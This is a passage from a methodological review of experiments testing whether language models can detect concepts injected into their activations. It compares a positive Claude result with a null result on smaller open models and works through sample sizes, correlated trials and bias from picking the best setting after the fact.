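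The number of values that training can adjust also matters. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a constant vector of 5,376 numbers raised Gemma3-27B's detection rate by 74.7 points, while Ferrara's fine-tuning adjusted roughly 20 million numbers. A single fixed vector can add little of a new detector, so most of the mechanism it relies on must already have been in the model.

An existing ability may be a by-product of earlier training. Macar and colleagues trained OLMo-3.1-32B on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs, each a better and a worse answer to the same request. The model's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate rose from −11.5 to +14.4 points. When they shuffled which answer counted as better, the difference was only +0.6 points. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), a related project that trains models to describe behaviours they have learned, leaves open whether the result is introspection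 in a strict sense and states that this needs further tests.

### Why the null does not settle the matter for Claude

OWMI differs from Lindsey's experiment in several ways, and they don't all matter equally.

Most of its alterations remove or replace activity, while Lindsey added a concept that did not fit the context. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because dropout also only removes activity, and most of the models Fornasiere and colleagues tested reported strong dropout. The strength of the alteration may matter more than whether it adds a concept.

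The choice of site is not a strong explanation for the null result either. The main experiments altered only the residual stream at layer 16, which is a third of the way through the deepest model and two thirds of the way through the shallowest. Lindsey's success rate peaked about two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, and the only OWMI model altered at that relative depth was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which seldom gave a usable answer. But Ferrara also tried attention heads, sparse-autoencoder features and layers 8 to 31 in three models, and found a d′ of 0.022 over 1,113 pairs.

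The answer format is a more serious difference. Ferrara told the models to return only a structured data object, while Lindsey let Claude answer freely. Macar and colleagues found that requiring a fixed "Detection: Yes/No" line suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Wording matters too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that an explanatory document brought out reports that a plain prompt had not.

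Model size could matter most. Ferrara's models have at most about 15 billion parameters, and all are far less capable than the Claude models, so Ferrara limits the conclusion to the models, alterations and questions tested. Running OWMI's alterations on a large open model with free-form answers would separate the effect of model size from the effect of answer format.

### How many items to test

Ferrara's simulation gives expected interval widths for other sample sizes. The last two columns below follow from those widths, because a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide and an effect of 2.8 standard errors has about an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero.

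| Test items | Expected width of the 95% interval for d′ | Smallest d′ with an 80% chance of detection | Equivalent AUROC, equal-spread normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.92 | 2.09 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Beyond about 32 items, halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many items. Detecting Reporter B's d′ of 0.50 with 80% probability would take about 100 items. These figures are rough because Ferrara estimated the variation between items from a trial run with only six questions.

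Small samples can also suggest abilities that aren't there. Mistral-7B had a d′ of 0.538 after 68 pairs and 0.370 after 74, but 0.022 over 3,646 pairs in the larger experiment.

Showing that an effect is negligible usually takes more data than detecting a large one. Suppose a model cannot tell altered trials from sham trials and says "yes" half the time. A researcher needs about 430 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the model's AUROC is within 5 points of chance, and about 10,700 of each for a margin of 1 point. It takes about 300 sham trials without a "yes" to conclude that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

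### Trials that share a concept

All these numbers depend on the assumption that trials are independent. Repeating a concept or a question adds less information than testing a new one, because repeated trials tend to give similar results.

If each concept has m trials and the correlation between two trials with the same concept is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent trials by a factor of

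1 + (m − 1)ρ

Macar and colleagues' mean detection rate of 38.2% came from 50,000 trials, 100 on each of 500 concepts. Treating the trials as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.4 points. But the 242 concepts that Gemma detected most easily averaged about 66%, and the other 258 about 9%. This suggests a standard deviation between concepts of about 0.3 and a correlation between trials on the same concept (ρ) of about 0.38. The variance of the mean is then about 39 times what it would be if the trials were independent, so the 50,000 trials give about as much precision as 1,300 independent ones. The margin of error for concepts beyond the 500 tested is about ±2.6 points.

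Adding concepts therefore narrows the margin of error much more than adding repeats. With the same variation, 1,000 trials on each of 50 concepts would give a margin of ±8.3 points, while one trial on each of 500 concepts would give ±4.3 points with one hundredth of the trials. For the same reason, resampling for a confidence interval should draw whole concepts or questions. Ferrara did this for the detection intervals, because the 11,216 pairs came from at most 384 questions.

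### Choosing the best setting afterwards

Lindsey's 20% came from the best combination of layer and strength, with 50 trials per combination. Suppose a researcher runs 50 trials at each of 40 settings, and the true success rate is 10% at every setting. By chance alone, the best setting will show about 20% on average. With 1,000 trials per setting, the best would show about 12%.

This does not mean that Claude's true rate was 10%. Success in Lindsey's sweep peaked in one region of the network, which random variation would not tend to produce. Opus 4.1 also succeeded on 9 of 50 trials (18%) when Lindsey changed the prompt but kept the setting. Since Lindsey had already chosen the setting, that figure is less inflated than the original.

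The remedy is to choose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and measure the success rate on another. Splitting by trial is not enough, because if the concept "garlic" happens to work well at layer 37, it will also do well there in the held-out trials, and the setting will look better than it is for other concepts. To use all the data, a researcher can divide the concepts in half, choose the setting on each half, test it on the other, and average the two results.

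Every choice, including those made after training, needs data separate from the test data. Macar and colleagues trained their constant vector on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others, but they also used those 100 to find the layer where the vector worked best. The gain of 74.7 points is therefore probably a little too high, though the vector improved detection over a broad range of layers. Choosing the layer on a third set of concepts would have avoided this bias.
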